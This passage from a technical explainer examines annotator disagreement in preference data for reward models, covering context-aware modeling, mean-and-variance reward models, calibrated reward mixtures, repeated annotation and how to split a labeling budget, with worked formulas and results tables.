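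A developer who sends disputed comparisons to more annotators will run into this too. Four votes can't be more divided than 2–2, so on average any further votes will look more agreed. The developer can avoid this by measuring agreement only among the new votes, not the ones that caused the comparison to be selected. Dsouza and Kovatchev write that the ambiguous comparisons still have no clear label, and that merging the formats would help about as much as discarding those comparisons.

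### Stating the context and asking again

The obvious remedy for an underspecified prompt is to add the missing information. In the earlier example of a request to explain inflation, suppose answer A is simple and answer B is technical, and half the annotators imagine a child asking while the other half imagine an economics student. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's for the child and 2 lower for the student, 88% of the first half and 12% of the second choose A. The overall vote is 50–50, and two annotators disagree half the time. If the prompt names the reader, that falls to 21%.

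Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put this argument into mathematical form. Let p(z) be the probability that a user who writes the prompt is in context z, let Δ_z be the true reward gap between the two responses in that context, and let hats mark the model's estimates. They define the overall gap Δ as the average of Δ_z over contexts, and show that

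|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

where both sums run over contexts. The first sum is the error in judging what people want once the context is known. The second is the error in guessing who is asking. Suppose a reward model knows both gaps in the inflation example exactly, but thinks that 70% of the people asking are children when half of them are. The first sum is zero and the second is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. The model will in fact favor the simple answer by 0.8, although the true average gap is zero. Pitis and colleagues suggest that developers might do better to spend annotation money on specifying contexts than on having people rank responses to ambiguous prompts.

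This helps only if the reward model uses the context. To test that, the team took more than 10,000 prompts from an existing dataset and had GPT-4 Turbo write two good responses to each, along with two contexts that reverse which response is better. In one example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response about vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza is better for a nutrition class, while one about restaurant profits is better for a business competition. Without the context, every model scored close to 50%, because each response is the better one in one of the two contexts. Existing models scored between 68% and 93% when given a short statement of what the response should do, and between 63% and 81% when they had to infer this from a description of the user's situation. A reward model trained on this kind of data scored 98.5% with the statements and 96%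 with the descriptions.

The paper's own authors checked 100 synthetic examples of each kind and agreed with the intended answers 97% and 95% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo had written the responses to fit the contexts, so the result shows that context can settle a dispute built around it. The same team also asked GPT-4 to guess a suitable criterion for each of 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous responses. These criteria barely changed the trained model's accuracy, which went from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy rose to 91% when GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, but a criterion written that way may reveal the answer. The guesses GPT-4 made without seeing the users' choices were probably plausible but not what those users had in mind, which is a reason to get the context from users where possible.

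In a later experiment, *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gave the context to human judges. The researchers collected 3,580 queries from five datasets, and three language models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. For each query, the models wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers, such as the budget for a trip to Switzerland or the age of a child who needs speech therapy. Three people recruited through Prolific judged each of 100 comparisons for three pairs of models. Some judges saw only the query, and others also saw one set of answers to the follow-up questions. In a third condition, the models also received those answers before responding. The table gives the average share of judges who sided with the majority.

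| Models compared | No context | Context for judges | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose in every case, but only the increase from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. The middle column is the closest test of asking annotators again with the context stated, because the models wrote their responses without it, as in the first column. Its increases were between 3 and 5 points, and none was significant on its own. Agreement was also weaker than all these percentages suggest, because three people choosing at random between two responses would score 75% on this measure, or about 69% if one vote in ten was a tie. The judges who saw the context first also had to check both responses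 against every follow-up answer, so some of the gain may come from working through a checklist, which a developer could add without any context.

The language-model judges in the same experiment gained more, up to 11 points, and all their gains were significant. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the models check stated requirements more systematically than people do. People were more inclined to call a tie when both responses met the requirements.

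Even annotators who know the setting can disagree. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark on whether an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences in a given situation, had three annotators judge every case and kept only the unanimous ones. The dropped cases included disputes over formatting within the same formal setting, where some annotators found a distinctive style easier to read and others found it out of place. Votes on such a comparison measure a real division among annotators, and restating the setting won't change it.

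Agreement is also weak evidence that the added context was the right one. Pitis and colleagues mention the extreme case of a context that names the preferred response, where annotators would agree perfectly but the developer would learn nothing about their preferences. A narrow criterion that few users care about has a milder form of the same problem. In the inflation example, the developer could get near-agreement by telling every annotator that the reader is a child, but would then train the model to give students the wrong answer. The developer needs two comparisons to cover both readers, each with its own labels. The four votes on the original prompt can't count towards either, because nobody recorded which reader those annotators had in mind.

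## Reward models trained on every annotator's label

A developer who has four votes on a comparison can train a reward model on all of them or collapse them into one label. Collapsing them wastes the extra votes, but keeping them all may also achieve little. Zhang and colleagues, who had sorted the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, trained reward models both ways on those two datasets.

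### Majority labels and all labels

The team trained several Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta. They trained some on the majority label for each comparison and others on every annotator's label as a separate example. Training on every label pulls the model's predictions towards the observed vote share, much as a soft label does. The table shows each model's confidence on held-out comparisons, measured as the probability it gave to the response it scored higher. This probability can't fall below 0.5, even when most annotators preferred the other response.

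| Held-out comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Disputed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Disputed, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
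| All comparisons | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

When trained on majority labels, the MultiPref model was slightly more confident on disputed comparisons than on agreed ones. Training on all labels lowered its confidence on both, but left it nearly the same for disputed comparisons (0.663) as for agreed ones (0.669). If its confidence matched the vote shares, it would be close to 1 on agreed comparisons and much closer to 0.5 on disputed ones.

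The all-label model was nevertheless well calibrated on average. Its mean confidence on MultiPref was 64.7%, and its picks matched 64.8% of individual annotators' labels. The majority-label model had a mean confidence of 76.2% but matched only 66.3% of labels, so it overstated agreement by about 10 percentage points. The extra labels therefore helped the model estimate how often people agree with its picks overall, but not which comparisons they agree on.

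A Bradley-Terry model can represent an even split by giving both responses the same score, so the formula allows a better result. One likely reason for the failure is that responses that differ greatly, for example in length, tend to get different scores and also to divide people. The models were less confident on ties, where the responses were presumably more alike. In the earlier example of people with opposite tastes in length, the fitted model also became more confident as the difference in length grew, although the population remained divided.

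### From two distributions to label probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a mean-and-variance model, a distributional reward model that gives each response an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ. A response that some people love and others dislike should get a large σ. The model predicts the labels on a comparison in four steps.

1. It predicts μ and σ for each response. Suppose they are 2.1 and 0.6 for A, and 1.0 and 0.8 for B.
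2. It works out the distribution of the difference between the two rewards. The mean is 2.1 − 1.0 = 1.1. If the rewards are independent, the variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the standard deviation is also 1.
3. It divides the possible differences into ranges. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything higher is a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs with a minus sign apply to B.
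4. It takes the area under the curve in each range as the predicted share of annotators. Here 34% prefer A significantly, 38% prefer it slightly, 22% call a tie, 5% prefer B slightly and fewer than 1% prefer B significantly.

Training then brings the predicted shares closer to the observed ones. The method also assumes that the two rewards are correlated when many annotators call a tie, which narrows the distribution of their difference. However, the team leaves this correlation out when it tests the model.

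The benefit of σ is clearest when the two average rewards are equal. Bradley-Terry then predicts 0.5 whatever the reason for the even split, while the mean-and-variance model can distinguish indifference from division:

| σ of each response | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 76% | 12% | 0% |
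| 2.0 | 30% | 13% | 14% | 13% | 30% |

This σ measures label ambiguity, so more annotators should not make it smaller.

### Picking out the disputed comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested whether each model could identify disputed comparisons without using the votes. For Bradley-Terry, they treated a small reward gap as a sign of a dispute. For the mean-and-variance model, they subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap, so a wide spread also counted as a sign of a dispute.

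Their measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen disputed comparison as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 AUROC | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.663 | 0.683 |
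| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.648 | 0.678 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| Zhang's mean-and-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.684 |
| Rating classifier | – | 0.648 | – | 0.659 |

The rating classifier predicts what share of annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely. It needs individual ratings, which only HelpSteer2 has.

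These gains are modest, because the paper's headline improvement of 0.16 is over Bradley-Terry models that did slightly worse than guessing. The best AUROCs are only 0.115 and 0.148 above chance. Suppose 39% of comparisons are disputed, as in MultiPref, and a developer sends the fifth that look most disputed to more annotators. If the model's scores for disputed and undisputed comparisons follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.615 means that about 53% of the selected comparisons would be disputed, compared with 39% under random selection.

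No model could reach an AUROC of 1 on this test, because four votes don't reliably show which comparisons divide people. Suppose half of all comparisons split people 90 to 10, the other half split them 60 to 40, and a comparison counts as disputed unless all four votes agree. Even a model that predicted every vote share exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.76. More annotators on the test set would raise the highest possible score and make the test a fairer measure of the models.

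The team also used the rating classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved one response that complied and another that refused, and 8 were underspecified. People could plausibly disagree about these prompts, but the team did not inspect a random sample for comparison, so it is unclear how much the classifier helped.

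### What anchors add

Zhang's model learns from ties and strengths of preference. Many datasets record only the winner. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show why that is not enough. In a mean-and-variance model, the probability that A wins is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves this probability unchanged. Average rewards of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict a vote share of 0.76, and so do averages of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. Because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can even differ from prompt to prompt. The spread on one prompt therefore can't be compared with the spread on another, however many annotators choose a winner on each.

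Fixed cut-offs such as Zhang's remove this freedom, since multiplying everything by ten would make predicted ties almost disappear. The earlier mean-and-variance method in the table ignores ties and preference strengths, and it had lower accuracy and AUROC on MultiPref. That is consistent with the argument, but the two methods also treat correlation differently.

Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual responses. One label records whether the response is above a low standard of quality, τ₁, and the other whether it is above a high one, τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the probabilities of passing each standard. Then

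σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the standards are −1 and 1, and 84% of people put a response above the lower standard and 50% put it above the higher one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, and solving the two formulas gives σ = 2 and μ = 1. If 98% put another response above the lower standard and 50% put it above the higher one, z₁ is about 2, so the average is the same but the spread is about half as large.

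In a simulation where the anchors came from the true distribution of opinions, the method recovered both the averages and the spreads, while the same model without anchors did not. The team had no human anchors for real responses, so it took the labels from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from DeepSeek-V4 language models acting as judges. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for models built on Llama-3.2-1B.

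| Training data | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

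Anchors improved accuracy on all four datasets, by between 1 and 19 points. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Skywork anchors raised accuracy from 78.3% to 82.9% on MultiPref but barely changed it on HelpSteer2 (from 88.2% to 88.0%). Soft labels were more accurate than majority labels on two datasets and less accurate on the other two, but had a better Brier score on three of the four.

The anchors probably did not help by measuring disagreement. Skywork always gives a response the same score, so each response stays on the same side of each standard, but the proof assumes that anchor labels vary as people's opinions do. Skywork also scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, well above any model in the table, so the simpler explanation is that the new models learned some of its judgement. RewardBench records one correct choice per comparison, so it can't test whether a model predicts the spread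 of opinions correctly. The team also discarded every comparison with a tied vote, and the "annotators" in PersonalLLM are ten reward models.

A fairer test would use human anchors. A developer could ask several people to rate each response as good, acceptable or bad, instead of asking more people which of two responses is better.

### Reward functions that vote like the population

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a mixture of reward functions. Each function has a weight, which counts toward whichever response the function scores higher. If the functions that score A higher have a total weight of 0.7, the mixture predicts that 70% of people prefer A. The mixture is pairwise calibrated if these predictions match the population's vote shares, and ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference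 is at most ε. An ε of 0.01 allows a typical error of 10 percentage points. These functions are supposed to disagree wherever people do, whereas disagreement among the members of an ordinary ensemble is a sign of missing data.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a mixture with an error of ε needs only on the order of 1/ε functions, however large the population. A simple version of the argument is to draw k people at random and give each one's reward function equal weight. The expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so at least one set of k functions must do that well. Twenty-five functions are enough for a typical error of 10 points, and a hundred for 5 points. The proof does not show how to find these functions, and finding a perfectly calibrated mixture is computationally intractable in general, even with a single prompt and known vote shares.

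A second theorem covers the removal of functions that disagree with almost everyone, but its guarantee is weak on very divided data. On MultiPref the average majority is 63%, so even the best single function disagrees with at least 37% of votes. At that level, any version of the theorem that excludes any function allows errors of more than 50 points in the remaining mixture.

The paper also shows that having few annotators increases the measured error. Even a perfect mixture differs from the observed votes by their sampling error, which for a 63–37 split is typically 24 percentage points with four annotators and 5 with a hundred. The added error is the same for every mixture, so on average it doesn't change which one fits best. More annotators per comparison would mainly help a developer check how good the chosen mixture is.

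The team trained one reward model on the vote shares, then trained each new model on the remaining errors and adjusted all the weights after each addition. It built mixtures of eight models from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. Mixtures of two to four models had lower error than the best possible single function, and the gains faded after about six.

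That comparison is easier to win than it seems, because a single function can only predict 0 or 1. On a 63–37 split, its squared error is at least 0.137. An equally weighted pair of any reward function and its exact opposite predicts 50–50 on every comparison. The pair has learned nothing, but it beats the best single function on any dataset where the average majority is below 75%, including MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The results on PersonalLLM (76%) and the Reddit summaries (84%) are better evidence. A comparison with a single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels would be a harder test, because that model's probabilities can match a 63–37 split.

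The functions in each mixture ranked new responses differently, but a function doesn't necessarily represent a real group of people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures can produce the same vote shares. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of a third of people in the second.

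### Several answers from one person

To tell such populations apart, a developer needs to know which answers came from the same person. The simplest case is asking someone the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that the gap between two disagreement rates isolates the differences that last. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i chooses A on any one occasion. Then

P(two people differ) − P(one person's two answers differ) = 2 · Var(pᵢ)

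The variance is zero if everyone has the same probability of choosing A, and it is largest when half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B. The paper also considers people who have no preference but must choose. All three cases below produce a 50–50 vote:

| Reason for the even split | Two people differ | One person's answers differ | Share choosing "no preference" if allowed |
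|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's judgement varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Adding a thousand annotators who each make one forced choice would not distinguish between the three possibilities. Asking the same annotators again identifies the second case, and offering a "no preference" option identifies the third.

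Suppose people change their answers on 32% of comparisons, about the rate in the small three-day study mentioned earlier, and two different people disagree on 45%. Lasting differences between people would then account for 13 percentage points of the disagreement. The other 32 points would remain even if the developer trained a separate reward model for each person.

The proof assumes that the two answers are independent once the person's leanings are fixed. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make lasting differences look larger. A lasting difference can also be a mistake, if someone misreads the question the same way each time. With the settings in the paper's simulation, the method's guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated pairs on a single comparison to choose the right way to handle the disagreement with 95% confidence. The simulation used at most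 64 pairs, but all its data were synthetic. As with second labels from different people, it makes more sense to estimate the rate over a group of comparisons.

One person's answers to different questions can show what kind of preference that person has. In the earlier example, 60% of people like longer answers and 40% like shorter ones, and the longer answer gets 58% of votes when the two differ by a hundred words. If each person judges two such comparisons, 79% choose the longer answer both times or the shorter one both times. If everyone had the same weak preference for length, only 51% would. A developer with one answer per person would see a vote of 58% to 42% in both cases.

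*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, reports a related 2024 argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise choices can be insufficient when groups have different preferences, and that developers may need "ternary" or otherwise richer feedback. One way to get linked answers is to ask one person to rank three responses, which would distinguish the two populations in the A, B, C example.

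Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, find a similar limit on learning the average reward across types of user. A vote between A and B splits 50–50 if everyone is indifferent, but also if a quarter of people give A a reward 6 higher and the rest give B a reward about 0.7 higher. In the second population, A's average reward is higher by about 1. Anonymous votes don't show this difference because they don't record how strongly people feel. Asking everyone twice would help, because the same person's two answers would differ 50% of the time in the first population and only 33% of the time in the second.

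Collecting more anonymous labels would give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Shirali and colleagues show that standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes a response wins against the alternatives in the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. In one of their examples, three responses have average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4 across two equally common types of user. Raising the third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% moves the first response ahead of the second, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences.

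They propose an approximate correction for datasets in which each label is paired with another from the same user. Exact learning would be possible if every type of user gave feedback on every comparison. But if a developer trains the language model directly on those comparisons, without a separate reward model, any method guaranteed to reach the right answer can use only the ones on which all types agree. To avoid discarding the rest, the developer has to train a reward model for each type.

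### The case for one majority reward

Much of this effort may be unnecessary if the deployed model has to give one answer. Suppose 60% of users prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the model can't tell who is asking. Always answering A gives 60% of users the response they prefer, while answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, to match the population, does so for only 52%. Shirali and colleagues also accept that a single policy may be better than personalisation where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

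Zhang's results give this view some support. On MultiPref, the majority-label model chose the annotators' preferred response about as often as the mean-and-variance model did, with accuracies of 0.663 and 0.664. Modelling disagreement therefore had no measurable benefit for a developer who only needs to know which response is more popular.

Reinforcement learning may also erase a split that the reward model has preserved. Let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and suppose that model writes A and B equally often. The policy that best trades off reward against the penalty writes them in the ratio

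P(A) / P(B) = exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

For a 75–25 vote, soft labels give a reward gap of about 1.1. If the penalty β is 1, the language model then writes A three times as often as B, which matches the vote. Training the reward model on the majority label of five annotators instead doubles the gap to 2.2 and raises the ratio to nine to one. But if β is 0.1, the ratio is about 60,000 to one even with soft labels, and Fang and colleagues used an even smaller β of 0.02. Training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, but it still pushes the language model towards always giving the more popular answer. Soft labels preserve the annotators' disagreement in the reward model, but the developer has to take separate steps to preserve it in the language model.

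Those steps require a decision rule. Halpern and colleagues suggest three: show users several answers or combine them into one, let users choose a version, or pick a version at random in proportion to its weight. For highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

Fang and colleagues tried a more cautious rule that scores each response by a low percentile of its distribution instead of its average. At the tenth percentile, the score is μ − 1.28σ. A response with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 0.62, while a more divisive one with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −0.56. In best-of-N tests, lower percentiles selected better responses, but another reward model judged them, not people. If σ measures disagreement, the rule avoids responses that a sizeable minority would dislike, which seems reasonable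 for medical advice but less so for poems.

The argument for the majority is weakest when the same people are outvoted every time. Suppose 1,000 comparisons all split 60 to 40. If the 40% are different people on each comparison, everyone gets the answer they prefer about 60% of the time. If they are always the same people, the majority reward gives 60% of users what they want every time and the other 40% never. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so the developer can tell which case applies only by having the same annotators judge many comparisons and recording who gave each label.

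## Many labels on few comparisons or one label on many

Money spent on another label for the same comparison can't be spent on labeling a new one. A developer who can afford 50,000 labels could collect ten on each of 5,000 comparisons or one on each of 50,000.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tried both collecting many labels on few comparisons and collecting one label on many. They trained language models as judges that read a prompt and two responses, A and B, and write the probability that B is better. Such a judge can serve many of the same purposes as a reward model, but it assesses pairs instead of scoring single responses, so it doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

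### How single labels can teach a probability

With ten labels on a comparison, the judge has a vote share to copy. If seven of the ten annotators preferred B, supervised fine-tuning trains it to write "0.7". With one label there is nothing to copy except 0 or 1, so the team used reinforcement learning with a reward based on a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. If the judge writes q, and the label y is 1 for B and 0 for A, the Brier reward is

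1 − (q − y)²

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer B and the judge's reward is 1 − (q − y)², where q is the probability it gives to B and y is 1 if the label favors B and 0 if it favors A. An answer of 0.75 earns 0.94 when the label favors B and 0.44 when it favors A, or 0.81 on average. Answers of 1 and 0.5 both average 0.75. A reward of 1 − |q − y| is not proper. An answer of 0.75 would then average 0.63 and an answer of 1 would average 0.75, so the judge would learn to give the more popular response a probability of 1.

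A single vote for B pulls the judge's answer toward 1, but if three quarters of the labels on similar comparisons favor B, the answer settles at 0.75. This works only if the judge doesn't memorize each comparison's label, a risk the team reduced by training on the data only once. Ordinary reward models learn from single labels in the same way, because their log loss is also a proper scoring rule.

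Li and colleagues used two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested the judges on 1,000 new comparisons with ten labels each. In the table, "error" is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the vote share, and "agreement" is how often the judge picked the majority label.

| Method | Labels | Gemma error | Gemma agreement | Qwen error | Qwen agreement |
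|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from the model's own probabilities | none | 0.1162 | 0.807 | 0.1775 | 0.738 |
| Temperature scaling | separate calibration set | 0.0839 | 0.807 | 0.1173 | 0.740 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.0972 | 0.831 | 0.1143 | 0.826 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.1033 | 0.821 | 0.1033 | 0.812 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.0934 | 0.855 | 0.1192 | 0.824 |
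| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.0764 | 0.871 | 0.0893 | 0.858 |

Under the Brier reward, Gemma's error was about a fifth lower with one label per comparison than with ten. When the team swapped the order of the responses, the judge reached the same verdict in 89% of cases with single labels and 84% with ten. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the wider range of prompts and recommend many single labels over fewer vote shares when the budget is fixed.

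### What the experiment leaves open

The two groups of judges differed in both training method and data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to write the exact digits of the vote share, so 0.8 is no better than 0.1 if the target is 0.9. Suppose the judge can't distinguish comparisons with a vote share of 0.9 from equally common ones with 0.3. Fine-tuning trains it to write each number half the time, which gives an average squared error of 0.18. The Brier reward trains it to write 0.6, which gives an average squared error of 0.09. The training method could account for a large difference between the groups even if they had the same data.

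The table suggests that the training objective matters a lot. With the same 50,000 single labels, switching from the Brier reward to the log reward raised Gemma's error by 0.017, nearly as much as the 0.021 gap between the Brier judge and the fine-tuned judge. On Qwen, the log reward did slightly worse than fine-tuning on vote shares.

The team partly addressed this by retraining Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. That judge did better than the untrained model but worse than the one trained on 50,000 single labels. This is better evidence that variety helps than the main table, but it comes from one run on one model. If the rerun also made a single pass through its data, it had a tenth as many updates, and too little training could explain some of the shortfall.

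Much of the error had little to do with the number of labels per comparison. Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds by one fitted constant. A constant of 2, for example, halves log-odds of 2.2 to 1.1, which lowers a prediction from 0.90 to 0.75. Temperature scaling reduced Gemma's error to 0.0839, lower than fine-tuning on 50,000 labels did, and closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the best judge. It barely changes which response scores higher, so agreement stayed at 0.807. A developer who only wants to correct overconfidence may not need a large labelling project of either kind.

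The labels also came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people. For each label, the model was randomly assigned one of seven personas. One preferred concise answers, one looked for depth and nuance, and an "everyday user" came up four times as often as each of the others. If the everyday user preferred A and the other six preferred B, the expected vote would be 40% for A and 60% for B. A judge can probably learn the effects of seven short instructions from single labels more easily than the many reasons why people disagree. The personas may also share blind spots, as the language-model judges in Kohli's study did.

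Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons from PandaLM, where three human experts judged each pair. The Gemma judge trained on single labels with the Brier reward agreed with the experts' majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 68.6% for plain fine-tuning and 72.5% for fine-tuning with written reasoning. For Qwen, the figures were 73.0%, 70.3% and 71.9%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so single labels had no clear advantage over the better of the two fine-tuned judges.

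Collecting ten labels on each of 5,000 comparisons costs the same as collecting one label on each of 50,000 only if the comparisons themselves are free. If preparing a comparison costs as much as four labels, the first plan costs as much as 70,000 labels and the second as much as 250,000. The first plan's budget would then cover only 14,000 single-label comparisons.

### The best number of labels for an average

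The cost of items has an exact effect when the developer wants to estimate an average. Suppose the aim is to learn how often one language model's responses beat another's. The developer draws N comparisons at random and collects m independent labels on each. Let B be the variance of the true vote shares between comparisons, and let W be the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a label within a comparison. The variance of the estimated win rate is then

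(B + W/m) / N

More labels per comparison reduce only the second part, while more comparisons reduce both. If a comparison costs c₀ to prepare and c₁ per label, the total cost is C = N(c₀ + c₁m). Solving for N and substituting gives

(B + W/m)(c₀ + c₁m) / C

After multiplying out, only two terms in the numerator depend on m. One is Bc₁m, which grows with the number of labels, and the other is Wc₀/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of labels is

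m = √((c₀/c₁) · (W/B))

Say two annotators disagree on 30% of comparisons, which makes W equal to 0.15. If each model wins half the time overall, the total variance of a single label is 0.25, leaving 0.10 for B. With a comparison that costs four times as much as a label, m = √(4 × 1.5), or about 2.4. A budget equal to the price of 6,000 labels would then give these results:

| Labels per comparison | Comparisons | Standard error of the win rate |
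|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1.44 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.32 points |
| 3 | 857 | 1.32 points |
| 5 | 667 | 1.40 points |
| 10 | 429 | 1.64 points |

One to five labels per comparison comes within about 10% of the best result, so a developer doesn't need to know the costs and variances exactly. If comparisons cost nothing to prepare, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one label each.

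For chatbot data, c₀ is often small. The prompts may come from existing logs, and a language model can write both responses cheaply, while every annotator has to be paid to read them. If a comparison costs a tenth as much as a label, the formula gives 0.4 in this example, so one label per comparison is best. c₀ is higher for a medical case that a doctor has to write from scratch.

The rule also assumes that no annotator's habits carry over from one item to the next. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter on measuring AI systems, covers generalizability theory, which divides variance into components and uses them to choose how many items and raters a study needs. As in the benchmark of emotional text with only three annotators, adding items doesn't remove the error that comes from who the raters are.

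### From an average to a reward model

A reward model has to predict votes on unlabelled comparisons, so it needs many weights instead of one average. By the information formula given earlier, ten labels on each of 5,000 comparisons give about as much information as one label on each of 50,000, if the model is correctly specified and the smaller set covers everything the model has to learn.

Linear regression shows how much that proviso matters. Suppose a model predicts vote shares from d features, and U is the variance in vote shares that no choice of weights can explain. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the error from fitting the weights to N comparisons with m labels each has an average square of

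(U + W/m) · d / (N − d − 1)

The table gives the typical size of this error when W = 0.15. In the last column, the developer spends the first plan's budget on single-label comparisons, if each comparison costs as much as four labels.

| Features | Unexplained variance | 5,000 × 10 | 50,000 × 1 | 14,000 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.7 points | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
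| 4,096 | 0 | 26 points | 12 points | 25 points |

With 100 features and a correct model, how the developer divides 50,000 labels among comparisons makes no difference. Labeling each comparison once works better if the features miss something about each comparison, because repeated labels measure the same quirk. It works much better with 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a language model, because ten labels per comparison leave only 5,000 comparisons, barely more than the number of weights. If the developer must also pay for each comparison, single labels lose their advantage, and with 100 features they do worse than repeated labels.

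A real reward model starts from pretraining, and its developers restrict its weights, so this problem would not give it errors of 26 points. It also changes its features during training. The square-root rule therefore can't give the right number of labels for a reward model. It does identify the costs and variances a developer should measure before choosing, and the regression shows that the developer should also measure how well the comparisons cover what the model has to learn.

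### Training on human labels

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, compared two training sets of human labels for natural language inference. One had 150,000 items with one label each, and the other had about 145,000 items with one label each plus 500 items with ten labels each. The multiple labels came from ChaosNLI, which has a hundred labels per item, and the test set was 500 other ChaosNLI items.

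The mixture brought the model's probabilities closer to the human vote shares. On the MNLI portion of the data, shuffling all the items together reduced the average distance from 0.312 to 0.256, and training on the ten-label items last reduced it to 0.213. Giving those items five or twenty labels instead of ten made no meaningful difference.

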